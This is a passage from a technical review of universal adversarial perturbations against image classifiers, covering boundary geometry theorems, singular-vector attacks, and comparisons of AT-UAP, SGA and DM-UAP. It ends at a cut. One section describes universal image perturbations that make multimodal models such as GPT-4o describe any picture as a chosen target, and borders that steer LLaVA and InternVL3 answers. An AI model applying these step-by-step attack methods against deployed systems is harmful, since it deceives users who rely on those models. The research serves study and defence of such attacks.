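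The result does not limit what an attacker can achieve, because the transplanted detail came from natural photographs and nobody had optimised it to work in other images. But if most non-robust cues work only in the right surroundings, an instance-specific perturbation can use whichever cues suit its image, while a universal one can use only the few that work almost anywhere. That would explain why the signal in universal perturbations is weak and why it declines rapidly as the base set grows.

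## The geometric explanation: directions shared across inputs

If most non-robust cues work only in certain contexts, a universal perturbation needs directions in which the network is vulnerable around almost every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that deep networks have such directions because the decision boundary has a similar shape near very different images. Their explanation depends only on the boundary, not on what the perturbation looks like or whether it predicts a class.

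### Boundary normals in a small subspace

Let $r(x)$ be the shortest perturbation that changes the label of image $x$. It is normal to the decision boundary at the point where it reaches it. In an input space of $d$ dimensions, a random vector usually has only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length along $r(x)$, so it must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as $r(x)$ to cross the boundary. For CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that length at about 20,000 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. If the normals near different images pointed in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would need to be about that long, but one of length 2,000 changes the labels of most images.

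These figures also give a typical length for $r(x)$, the shortest instance-specific perturbation. CaffeNet's input has about 155,000 values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 390 and $r(x)$ is about 51 long. A universal perturbation is therefore roughly 40 times as long as $r(x)$.

To measure how closely the normals align, they computed $r(x)$ for many validation images, scaled each vector to length 1, and made these the columns of a matrix $N$. Its singular values measure how strongly the columns concentrate along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In a linear classifier with two classes, all normals are parallel and only one singular value is above zero. If the normals were random, the singular values would decline slowly. CaffeNet's declined quickly, so a low-dimensional subspace contains most of the normals.

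They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace of the first 100 singular vectors. It changed the label of nearly 38% of new images, well above the 10% for unrestricted random vectors but far below the 85% for the universal perturbation. Restricting the vector to this subspace evidently helps, but some directions in it work much better than others.

### The theorem for flat boundaries

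In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) formalized this observation as a theorem and proved another for curved boundaries. For simplicity, they measured lengths in units of the distance to the boundary, so $\|r(x)\|_2=1$ for every image.

The flat model treats the region around $x$ as a strip. For any vector $v$ within a radius $\rho$ that satisfies $|r(x)^\top v|\ge 1$, either adding $v$ to the image or subtracting it changes the label. The theorem allows both signs because no single vector fools more than half of the images when a linear classifier has two balanced classes. For example, a vector that moves images of cats across the boundary moves images of dogs further away from it.

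Suppose a subspace $S$ of dimension $m$ contains at least a share $1-\tau$ of the length of almost every normal, and the strip model holds up to the radius

$$\rho=\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\,(1-\tau)},$$

where $e\approx 2.718$ and $\delta$ is the tolerated share of failures. Then some vector $v$ of length at most $\rho$ changes the label of at least $1-\delta$ of the images when added or subtracted.

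The proof draws $v$ at random from all vectors of length $\rho$ in $S$. For any one image, $v$ reaches far enough along the normal with probability at least $1-\delta$. On average, a random $v$ therefore works on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the images, so at least one $v$ must work on at least that fraction.

The bound fits the CaffeNet experiment fairly well. With $m=100$ and a length of about 39 times the distance to the boundary, it guarantees that either a random vector or its negative fools 58% of images on average. One random vector therefore fools at least 29% on average, and the measured figure was 38%. The agreement is only rough because the calculation assumes that all images are equally far from the boundary and that all normals lie entirely in the subspace.

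The bound is much less useful for high fooling ratios. Reaching 85% with $m=100$ would require a length of about 5,600, even with a free choice of sign. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observe that the normals of deep networks usually spread over more dimensions than there are classes. With $m=1{,}000$, the bound rises to about 17,700, almost the length of random noise. They therefore consider the flat model only a partial explanation.

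### Curvature in two dimensions

When the decision boundary is curved, a perturbation perpendicular to its normal can still cross it. Suppose an image $x$ is at the origin of a plane and the nearest boundary point is $(0,1)$. If the boundary is a horizontal line, no horizontal perturbation reaches it. Suppose instead that the boundary is a circle of radius 5 centred at $(0,-4)$, and that the network gives every point inside it the same label as $x$. The nearest boundary point is still $(0,1)$, but a horizontal perturbation can cross the boundary at $(3,0)$, since $3^2+4^2=5^2$.

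A second image $x'$ lies at the origin of its own copy of the plane, and its boundary is a circle of the same size centred at $(0,4)$. The boundary point nearest $x'$ is $(0,-1)$, so the shortest perturbation that fools $x$ moves $x'$ deeper into its own region. The horizontal vectors $(3.5,0)$ and $(-3.5,0)$ each take both images across their boundaries. A single vector can fool both images, even though their normals point in opposite directions, because their boundaries curve along the same horizontal direction.

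### The theorem for curved boundaries

The general theorem describes the boundary near $z=x+r(x)$ with a quadratic formula. Let $F$ be the difference between the scores of the two classes that meet there, $H_z$ the matrix of its second derivatives, and $\alpha_x$ the length of its gradient divided by that of $r(x)$. The model assumes that a vector $v$ within radius $\rho$ changes the label whenever

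$$(v-r(x))^\top H_z\,(v-r(x))+\alpha_x\,r(x)^\top(v-r(x))\ \ge\ 0.$$

The published condition has $\le$, but the proof uses $\ge$, which is the version that makes sense.

The main assumption is that the boundaries near almost all images curve in a shared subspace $S$ of dimension $m$. For a random direction in $S$, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the boundary must have a curvature of at least $\kappa$ in the plane through that direction and the normal. By the inequality above, the part of the class region in that plane then lies within a disk of radius $1/(2\kappa)$, which in the worked example means $\kappa=0.1$. The theorem makes no assumption about where the normals point. It guarantees a single vector that fools at least $1-\delta-\beta$ of the images, with a length of at most

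$$\rho=\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

The proof again draws a random vector from $S$, this time $\rho v$ with $\|v\|_2=1$. If the curvature condition holds, the left side of the inequality, divided by $\alpha_x$, is at least

$$\kappa\rho^2-(1-\kappa)+\rho(1-2\kappa)\,v^\top r(x).$$

The first term comes from curvature and grows with the square of the vector's length. The second reflects the distance to the boundary. The last can have either sign, but it is usually small because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given normal. A long enough vector therefore crosses the boundary for most images, and averaging over images completes the proof as before.

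With $\kappa=0.1$, $m=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound in the curved model is 5.6 times the distance to the boundary, compared with 165 times in the flat model. Increasing $m$ raises the flat bound, where $m$ is the number of dimensions over which the normals spread, but lowers the curved bound, where $m$ is the number of dimensions with shared curvature.

### Do real networks have shared curvature?

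Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the assumption on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10. They averaged the curvature matrices at boundary points near 100 training images and took the most curved directions of the average as the subspace. When the subspace was small, the boundary near 1,000 validation images also curved strongly in those directions.

Random vectors from this subspace changed the label of nearly 85% of validation images, at one fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool most images. The original algorithm fooled a similar share but needed at least 2,000 training images to do so. Random vectors from the subspace of normals changed far fewer labels. The original algorithm does not use curvature, but its universal perturbations also pointed in directions where the boundary was strongly curved, on both LeNet and CaffeNet. In random directions, the boundary was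 nearly flat.

This is good evidence that curvature matters on LeNet. On ImageNet, the evidence is plotted cross-sections of the boundary, without a comparable fooling test. Curvature also needs careful definition, because many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The boundary of such a network is made of flat pieces, so strictly speaking its curvature is either zero or undefined. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) explain in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that researchers measure curvature from gradients at nearby points, which in effect replaces the flat pieces with a smooth surface.

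*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) instead describes decision boundaries as largely linear, because flat surfaces fit them well. The two findings need not conflict. If a boundary is flat in most directions, a flat surface can fit it well overall and still miss its curvature in the few directions that matter for universal perturbations.

### Universal perturbations as singular vectors

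One can also look for shared directions inside the network, without locating its decision boundary. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for the pattern that most disturbs a chosen hidden layer. For a small perturbation $v$, the layer's output changes by approximately $J(x)v$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ contains the derivative of every output of the layer with respect to every pixel. They stack the Jacobians of a batch of images into one tall matrix $A$ and solve

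$$\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\ \|Av\|_q.$$

The solution is the $(p,q)$-singular vector of $A$, and a generalised power iteration computes it. Here $p=\infty$, to limit the change to each pixel, and $q=10$, which gives the largest changes in the layer the most weight.

1. Start from an initial pattern $v$.
2. Compute $Av$, the change that the pattern causes in each output of the layer for every image in the batch.
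3. Raise the size of each entry to the power $q-1$ and keep its sign.
4. Multiply the result by $A^\top$, which turns it back into one value per pixel.
5. Keep only the sign of each value, as the limit on single pixels requires, and use the result as the new $v$.
6. Repeat from step 2 until $\|Av\|_q$ stops growing, then multiply the pattern by 10 brightness levels.

Automatic differentiation computes both products without forming the full matrix, which would take roughly 30 terabytes for one VGG-19 layer and 64 images. The calculation uses neither the labels nor the network's final predictions.

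The table gives the results for four layers, with the same 64 images throughout and fooling ratios on 50,000 validation images.

| Layer | VGG-16 singular value | VGG-16 fooling ratio | VGG-19 singular value | VGG-19 fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| block2_pool | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| block3_conv1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| block3_conv2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| block3_conv3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

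The best perturbation computed for ResNet-50 came from its first layer and fooled the network on 44% of images. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled ResNet-50 on slightly more, 47%.

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the largest singular value could measure a network's robustness, but the table gives little support for this. VGG-16 has a larger value than VGG-19 in every row, yet the best perturbation for VGG-19 fools the network on more images. On both networks, the layer with the smallest value in the table produced the best perturbation. How strongly a perturbation disturbs a layer therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how often it changes the label.

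Their method is most impressive when few images are available. With 16 images it fooled VGG-19 on 56% of the test set, while the original algorithm reached roughly 20% with 128. But it levelled off at about 63%. The original algorithm reached 78% with 10,000 images, and the later gradient-based method of Zhang and colleagues reached 95%. A few images are therefore enough to find a direction to which an early layer is sensitive for almost any input, but this sensitivity explains only part of the fooling rate that universal perturbations can reach.

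Later work has kept the basic idea. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) looks for singular vectors that change only some of the pixels. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies a similar approach to networks that recover messages sent over a noisy channel, deriving one common direction from the loss gradients for many received signals.

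### Vulnerable directions that also help classification

Jetley and colleagues asked what networks use the curved directions for. They computed such directions for each class and then moved test images along them by varying amounts. When images moved far enough along some directions, the network gave almost all of them the label of that class. One direction for a CIFAR-10 network looked like faint diamond stripes, and adding them to an image of a deer made the network label it "frog". Other directions moved images out of the class, and flat directions had almost no effect.

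As in the two-dimensional example, adding a pattern often had much the same effect as subtracting it. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn this symmetry because contrast can reverse in nature without changing what an object is, as with a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky.

The curve that relates the class score to the amount of the pattern also had almost the same shape for most images. It moved up or down from image to image, but otherwise changed little. If $a$ is the component of the image along the direction and $b$ is the rest of the image, the score of class $c$ is approximately

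$$F_c(x)\approx G(a)+H(b).$$

A pattern along a direction shared across inputs contributes about the same amount to the score for any image, which makes it universal. Each direction is associated with a particular class, which also explains why even untargeted universal perturbations move most images into a few dominant classes.

To test whether networks need these directions, they kept only the image components along selected directions. A relatively small number of the most curved directions often preserved much of the network's accuracy, while the flattest contributed little. When they restricted an instance-specific attack to different sets of directions, it needed only small perturbations along the directions useful for classification and much larger ones along the others.

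They conclude that removing a network's vulnerable directions necessarily lowers its accuracy. When they reduced images for AlexNet from 227 to 100 pixels per side and enlarged them again, accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. Perturbations computed for the original network then fooled it on only 41.7% of images, but at ten times the length they fooled it on 88.3%. All the networks had ordinary training, so the experiments do not show that every possible classifier faces this trade-off.

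This result anticipated the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial perturbations exploit useful features. It can be reconciled with the weak signal that Park and colleagues found in universal perturbations, because Jetley and colleagues kept many directions at once and tested the original network. Many directions together can support accurate classification even if a new network learns little from a single universal pattern.

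### Proofs for trained networks

The theorems on flat and curved boundaries assume a geometry without explaining why training would produce it. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) derive universal perturbations from the training process. Both papers study ReLU networks with two layers of weights that sort inputs into two classes, $y=\pm1$. Training minimizes the logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The results require training to reach a low loss, but they hold for any number of units and any starting weights.

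| | Vardi and colleagues | Frei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Nearly perpendicular points, all of length $\sqrt d$ | $k$ Gaussian clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$ |
| Size of the training set | $m$ points, fewer than the input has dimensions | Can be much larger than the number of dimensions |
| Inputs that the perturbation fools | All training points | Almost all new points from the clusters |
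| Direction of the perturbation | $\sum_i y_i x_i$, over the training points | $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, over the cluster centres |
| Length, if both classes have a fixed share | At most of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ | At most of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ |

Both proofs use an earlier result that, under gradient flow, the weights of such a network converge in direction to a stationary point of an optimization problem. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training point an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. At a stationary point, each unit's weight vector is a combination of training points. The perturbation adds a small multiple of every training point or cluster centre, so it affects many units at once.

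Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with $d$ perpendicular training points, half in each class. In one possible network, each unit responds to a single point and stays inactive near the others, so flipping a label takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/2$. A second network gives the same outputs on these points with smaller weights and no thresholds. Every unit is then on the verge of responding to every point, and a perturbation of length $2\sqrt2$ flips a label by slightly activating all the units of the opposite class. With 10,000 dimensions, the lengths are 50 and about 2.8. Training favours small weights, so it tends to produce networks of the second, more fragile kind.

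In both theorems, the perturbation $z$ has to be subtracted from positive examples and added to negative ones, so a fixed $z$ fools only one class. These proofs therefore explain a shared direction, as the flat theorem does, but not a fixed vector that fools more than 90% of ImageNet images. They do not use curvature either. According to Frei and colleagues, the trained network is sensitive to the directions of all the clusters, much like a linear classifier.

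The effect extends somewhat beyond the proven cases. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on as many as $d^{1.5}$ random points in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ up to 1,000. Perturbing along a single direction flipped the classification of every point on the margin. These points, which have the smallest outputs on the correct side, made up at least 92% of the data. The data came from a uniform distribution, so they were much simpler than photographs.

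More recent theoretical papers study related questions. *Feature Averaging* (2024) finds that networks trained by gradient descent on clustered data learn averages of features, which makes them easier to fool. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the label of a given input. But the proof is for networks with random weights, and the perturbation is fitted to that one input.

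### Does the shared direction persist at an altered input?

None of these theorems covers an input that already has an instance-specific perturbation. Vardi and colleagues consider training points, while the other results on universal perturbations apply to inputs drawn from the data distribution. The theorems extend to an altered image only if it is still vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions.

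Frei and colleagues come closest to covering altered inputs. They note that their result also holds for other kinds of noise around the cluster centres, provided the noise has only a small component in any given direction. The noise can have about the same norm as the centres, which is possibly much larger than the norm of the universal perturbation. But a counter-perturbation can violate the condition by lying entirely along the vulnerable direction. The proof therefore supports robustness to random noise but not resistance to counter-perturbations.

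The curved-boundary theorem could in principle apply to images altered by non-adaptive counter-perturbations, if the decision boundaries near those images also curved in a shared subspace. However, a counter-perturbation that makes the network more confident may also move the image further from the boundary, so the universal perturbation might have to be longer. The proof fails for adaptive counter-perturbations because it relies on the universal vector being drawn independently of the images, and an adaptively altered image depends on that vector.

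In the two-dimensional example, a universal perturbation can fail even though its direction still leads out of the class region. The vector $(3.5,0)$ fools $x$ because the boundary is 3 units away in that direction. A non-adaptive counter-perturbation of length 0.5 towards the centre of the circle moves $x$ to $(0,-0.5)$, where the horizontal distance to the boundary is 3.57, so the universal perturbation is now too short. An adaptive counter-perturbation starts from $(3.5,0)$, which is 5.32 units from the centre, and needs a length of about 0.32 to get back inside the circle.

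The additive scores that Jetley and colleagues found suggest that shared directions might persist in real networks too. If the contribution $G(a)$ hardly depends on the rest of the image, changing the rest should leave $G(a)$ mostly intact. But a counter-perturbation can still restore the label by reducing $a$, or by changing $H(b)$ or the scores of other classes. The additive pattern was also observed only on natural images, and a counter-perturbation could move an image to where the pattern no longer holds.

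Earlier work that Jetley and colleagues cite found that the average curvature of the boundary usually has the opposite sign near adversarial images from the one it has near natural images. Measurements from natural images may therefore not apply to altered ones. But those adversarial images had already crossed the boundary, while a counter-perturbation that reinforces the correct label keeps the image on its original side, so the reversal may not occur there. Measuring the curvature near counter-perturbed images, in the subspace computed from natural images, would test directly whether the shared directions persist.

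## Do higher fooling ratios show resistance or better generalisation?

AT-UAP's universal perturbations fool classifiers on more images than those of earlier methods. Li and colleagues think that training against altered images removes brittle features and leaves a more robust pattern. Another explanation is that this training reduces overfitting. An attacker optimises the pattern on a limited base set, so part of it may exploit details of those images and have no effect on new ones. The altered images could act as extra training data.

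If the inner step removes brittle features, the pattern should withstand counter-perturbations better than an ordinary pattern that fools equally many unaltered images. If the step only reduces overfitting, the pattern should have no such advantage. In that case, the gap in fooling ratio between the base set and new images should narrow, the gain should shrink as the base set grows, and methods that never alter an image should be able to produce the same gain.

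The comparison with extra training data is not exact. As written, AT-UAP's inner step does not use the universal perturbation, so it alters a given photograph the same way every time and adds little variety. It could still reduce overfitting by making the classifier harder to fool on each training image, which would give the universal perturbation some margin on new images.

### SGA: better gradients from unaltered images

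Stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA) is a useful comparison because it does not change the images. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposes SGA as an improvement on SPGD, the plain mini-batch method introduced in *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018). At each update, SPGD moves every value of the pattern by a fixed step in the direction given by the sign of the averaged gradient.

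Taking the sign discards the gradient's size. If the gradient for one pixel is 0.70 on one batch and −0.01 on the next, the two steps cancel, although the first gradient is 70 times larger in size. Larger batches give steadier gradients, but Liu and colleagues argue that large batches tend to lead to sharp maxima, where the loss is high on the base set but drops when the images or the network change slightly.

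SGA combines small batches with steady updates:

1. Draw a large batch of 250 images and make a temporary copy of the pattern.
2. Draw a small batch from the large one (ten images for the VGG networks and ResNet-152), compute the gradient, and move the copy one sign step.
3. Repeat this 100 times, adding up the gradients without rounding them to signs.
4. Discard the copy and move the real pattern one step along the sign of the sum.

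In the example, the sum is 0.69, so the pixel's value increases. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement, because keeping the copy's final position instead of using the summed gradient gave clearly worse results.

Park and colleagues found that batch size and learning rate had little effect on how well their patterns generalised, as long as the learning rate was reasonable and the optimisation made enough passes over the base set. They used far fewer classes, but their result suggests that SGA's advantage may depend partly on how long the optimisation runs.

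### DM-UAP: altering both images and weights

DM-UAP, the method that Zhang, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, extends AT-UAP's idea to the network itself. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, the objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_{\theta_i^*}(x_i^*+\delta),y_i\big),$$

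where

$$(\theta_i^*,x_i^*)=\arg\min_{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2\le\rho,\ \|x'-x_i\|_2\le r}L\big(f_{\theta'}(x'),y_i\big).$$

The second line defines the nearby weights and nearby image that together make the network most confident of its original label $y_i$. The neighbourhood sizes $\rho$ and $r$ limit how far the weights and the image can move, respectively. With $\rho=0$, only the images change, as in AT-UAP. The universal perturbation $\delta$ does not appear in the second line, so the counter-perturbations are non-adaptive by definition.

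Finding separate weights for every image would take too much memory, so each batch of 125 images shares one altered network. The steps for a batch are as follows.

1. Record the labels that the original network gives the unaltered images.
2. Starting from the original weights, take ten steps that lower the loss on those images.
3. Hold the new weights fixed and take ten steps that alter each image to lower the loss further.
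4. Add $\delta$ to the altered images, compute the gradient through the altered network, update $\delta$ with Adam, and clip it to 10 brightness levels.

The next batch starts from the original weights. Both neighbourhoods grow in equal steps over 20 epochs, up to $\rho=1$ and $r=32$. Unlike AT-UAP with photographs, DM-UAP therefore produces different versions of the same image during training.

### Nearly equal results at 10,000 images

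White-box fooling ratios are measured on the network used to compute the pattern. Averaged over AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, they are 94.88% for AT-UAP, 94.98% for SGA and 95.92% for DM-UAP. SGA thus matches AT-UAP without using counter-perturbations.

DM-UAP's lead of about one point over SGA is uncertain. Zhang, Xu and colleagues obtained the SGA figure by running its public code. Liu and colleagues themselves report 95.93%, practically the same as DM-UAP, for a version with momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step.

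Momentum also helps the plain method. In Liu and colleagues' results, SPGD with momentum averages a white-box fooling ratio of 95.15%, slightly above AT-UAP's. AT-UAP trained on far fewer images, with 1,000 batches of 32 against SPGD's 20 passes over 10,000. Even so, an attacker with 10,000 photographs can evidently reach AT-UAP's fooling ratio without training against altered images.

### Larger gains with 500 images

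Zhang, Xu and colleagues also reran AT-UAP and compared it with SPGD at two base-set sizes. They computed a pattern on each network and tested it on all five. The table gives AT-UAP's fooling ratio minus SPGD's, in percentage points, first averaged over all five networks and then for the source network alone.

| Source network | All five, 10,000 images | All five, 500 images | Source only, 10,000 images | Source only, 500 images |
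|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −1.50 | −1.51 | +0.44 | +4.60 |
| GoogLeNet | +8.38 | +27.36 | +6.46 | +25.28 |
| VGG-16 | +0.27 | +12.40 | +3.87 | +17.03 |
| VGG-19 | +0.81 | +15.89 | +2.57 | +22.53 |
| ResNet-152 | +1.53 | +38.00 | +1.74 | +61.62 |
| Average | +1.90 | +18.43 | +3.02 | +26.21 |

The source-only columns are the better guide to overfitting to the training images, because the other averages also depend on transfer. In these columns, AT-UAP's average gain over SPGD is almost nine times as large with 500 training images as with 10,000. Part of the difference arises because SPGD trained on 10,000 images already fools the source network on 91.7% of images, which leaves less room for improvement. But AT-UAP also removes a larger share of SPGD's remaining failures with 500 images (about 66%) than with 10,000 (about 36%).

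This favours the overfitting explanation. A perturbation computed from only 500 images can easily come to depend on their peculiarities, but more of these average out over 10,000 images, which leaves less overfitting to correct. If universal perturbations always contained many brittle features, we would expect AT-UAP to keep a larger advantage.

Whether the cause is resistance or better generalisation, the gain should be larger with 500 images. Li and colleagues attribute the brittle features to limited data, so on their account a smaller base set leaves more of these features in the pattern for the inner step to remove. The two explanations differ only on whether the resulting pattern is harder to counteract.

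SGA's results support the overfitting explanation more directly. With 500 images, it improved on SPGD by an average of 16.0 points across the five networks, close to AT-UAP's 18.4. Its white-box fooling ratios were higher than AT-UAP's on AlexNet and both VGG networks. But on ResNet-152, SGA reached only 43.0%, compared with 80.5% for AT-UAP, so altering the images can provide a benefit that better gradients do not.

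The gains may also be large because the baseline had too little training. If the batch size and number of epochs stayed the same, 500 images allow only 80 updates, compared with 1,600 for 10,000 images. SPGD's pattern for ResNet-152 fooled the network on 18.9% of new images. The pattern may have overfitted, or it may have failed on its base set too. We can't tell which, because neither group reports fooling ratios on the base set.

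One test suggests that much of the gain comes from more efficient updates. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used 500 images to compute patterns jointly on AlexNet and VGG-16, then tested them on six networks. Adding momentum to SPGD, without altering the images, raised the average fooling ratio by 17.1 points, about two thirds of the 24.8-point gain from AT-UAP.

The gain of 8.38 points on GoogLeNet, the largest with 10,000 images, depends on an unusually weak SPGD baseline. SPGD's average fooling ratio across the five networks was 62.8% in this comparison but 68.6% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. AT-UAP's originally published result is only 2.6 points above that 68.6%, and 0.3 points above SPGD with momentum. Across all five source networks, AT-UAP led the momentum version by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

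AT-UAP did worse than SPGD on average only when AlexNet was the source network, because a small gain on AlexNet itself came with losses on other networks. Li and colleagues had noticed a similar problem. Their AlexNet pattern made with photographs fooled VGG-16 on 62.4% of images, compared with 72.3% for the one made without. They suggested that the first pattern had overfitted its training data, but it still fooled AlexNet on 97.0% of new images, so it may instead have become too specialised to AlexNet.

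In both the SGA and the DM-UAP experiments, the fooling ratio levelled off as the base set of images grew. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) reports that an ordinary universal perturbation needed 4,000 images to reach a success rate of about 80% on GoogLeNet, while an attack that also distorted the image's geometry needed only 1,000.

### Image and weight neighbourhoods

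Using 500 training images, Zhang, Xu and colleagues varied the two neighbourhood sizes separately, testing $r$ from 1 to 100 with $\rho=4$, and $\rho$ from 1 to 16 with $r=32$. Altering both images and weights beat altering only one at every size tested. The best size for each neighbourhood depended on whether they altered both or only one.

The benefit of altering weights fits the overfitting explanation well. The weights change slightly from batch to batch, so a pattern gains less from exploiting a peculiarity of one exact set. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) gives a similar reason for training one pattern against several models: their conflicting gradients keep the pattern from specialising too much in any one model. But a feature that depends on the exact weights could also be called brittle, so the benefit of altering them does not rule out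 Li and colleagues' account.

The order of the steps also matters. Altering the weights first and the images second always beat training without alterations. The reverse order did so only sometimes, and alternating between the two was consistently worse than making no alterations. Zhang, Xu and colleagues explain that weights fitted to altered images may no longer suit real photographs. Stronger opposition during training is therefore not enough to raise the fooling ratio.

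The ablation on $r$ can't show how resistance depends on the strength of the opposing perturbations, because it reports only fooling ratios on ordinary images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the stated universal bound of 10/255 suggests, $r=32$ is about twice the greatest possible $\ell_2$ length of the universal perturbation. Training against perturbations that large might well produce a resistant pattern, but a larger $r$ could increase resistance and still lower the fooling ratio.

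### Overfitting in recent attacks on multimodal models

*LymphNode* (May 2026) still lists SGA and DM-UAP among recent advances in universal perturbations. Newer work on models that process both images and text compares success on the base set with success on new images, which the SGA and DM-UAP experiments do not do.

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) computed patterns on openly available image encoders and tested them on commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each pattern was meant to make the model describe any picture as if it were a chosen target image. The table gives success rates on GPT-4o, first for images in the base set and then for new ones.

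| Images in the base set | Plain universal method | Lu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.0% / 3.7% | 95.0% / 9.0% |
| 5 | 72.0% / 9.0% | 98.0% / 27.0% |
| 10 | 73.0% / 23.3% | 87.0% / 42.3% |
| 20 | 66.7% / 38.0% | 85.5% / 61.7% |

With two images, the plain method overfits almost completely. With 20, it does worse on the base set but ten times better on new images. Lu and colleagues improve on it by comparing each perturbed image with several crops of the target, giving more weight to the parts that match best, and starting from a pattern trained on many other targets. None of these changes involves counter-perturbations. The starting pattern alone raised success on new images from 52.0% to 61.7%. These base sets are much smaller than those for ImageNet classifiers, but the results show that better generalisation can produce large gains without training for resistance.

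A dominant pattern can apparently still overfit. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Router*, trained visible borders that make a model give a different chosen answer for each kind of scene. In an analysis of the model LLaVA, they found that a border shifted the features of all images towards those of the border on a black background, which they call a "dominant shift". In a separate test on driving scenes, a border for another model, InternVL3, succeeded on 100% of training images but only 61% of test images, which they attribute to a training set of only 50 images.

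### An experiment to separate the explanations

A fair test would compute universal perturbations for the same network with the same loss, optimiser, size limit and number of updates, changing only the training images:

- unaltered photographs
- photographs with fitted counter-perturbations, as in AT-UAP
- photographs with random noise of the same length
- photographs with ordinary random changes

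For the last group, an example to follow is *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which rotates, scales, shifts and flips the perturbed images, covers parts of them with random patches, and uses weight decay on the pattern to prevent overfitting.

Each group would need base sets of several sizes, for example 500, 10,000 and 100,000 images. Measuring fooling ratios on both the base set and new images would distinguish overfitting from insufficient training, because a pattern that fails even on its own base set hasn't overfitted.

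To test resistance, one would give the other groups more training images until their patterns fooled as many new, unaltered images as the AT-UAP pattern, then compare how often counter-perturbations restored the correct label. Suppose an ordinary pattern and the AT-UAP pattern each fool 90% of unaltered images. If counter-perturbations of a given size restore the correct label on 60% of the images fooled by the ordinary pattern but only 30% of those fooled by the AT-UAP pattern, training against altered images has made the pattern more resistant. If they restore 60% for both, AT-UAP's advantage was better generalisation.

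The experiment would not take much work or computing time, even with adaptive counter-perturbations. Code for AT-UAP, SGA and DM-UAP is public, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues computed a pattern for VGG-16 in less than two and a half hours with DM-UAP, the slowest of the three.

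## When a perturbation fitted to one image can undo a universal one

A counter-perturbation can always restore the original prediction if its maker knows the universal perturbation and has the same bound. If the bound is smaller or the maker knows less, the outcome depends on the network. The closest experiments come from defences that add a small perturbation of their own to every input before classifying it.

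### Subtracting the pattern

If $\delta$ satisfies $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$, then so does $-\delta$, because a norm ignores the sign. Anyone who knows $\delta$ can therefore choose $\eta=-\delta$, which gives

$$f(x+\delta+\eta)=f(x).$$

Subtracting the universal perturbation $\delta$ restores the original photograph, so the classifier gives its usual label. This works for every image, network and norm, whether or not the pattern is dominant and whichever features it exploits. If brightness limits cut off part of $\delta$ at some pixels, subtracting what remains still works, because the remaining perturbation is smaller there and its negative is within the bound. So no universal perturbation resists adaptive counter-perturbations of every size.

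This limits Li and colleagues' objective for AT-UAP, in which the counter-perturbation can depend on $\delta$. If the inner budget were large enough to allow $-\delta$, no universal perturbation could raise the average loss above its value on clean photographs. The objective can therefore only reward resistance to smaller counter-perturbations.

A counter-perturbation with a smaller budget in the same norm can still subtract part of the universal perturbation. If the universal perturbation changes each pixel by up to 10 brightness levels, a counter-perturbation of up to 4 levels can remove 40% of it at every pixel. The best adaptive counter-perturbation does at least as well. The share of images that stay misclassified therefore can't exceed the share that the universal perturbation fools at 60% strength, which can be measured without fitting a counter-perturbation to each image.

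A defender can also learn a universal perturbation more easily than an instance-specific one, because every attacked image carries the same pattern. Suppose a pixel's value has a standard deviation of 60 levels across photographs. Subtracting the known average of clean photographs from the average of 10,000 attacked images then gives the pattern with an error of about 0.6 levels per value. The defender can subtract this estimate from every later image. This assumes that all 10,000 images carry the pattern, which a defender would rarely know. Averaging would reveal nothing useful about perturbations that differ from image to image.

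### Different norms in a linear model

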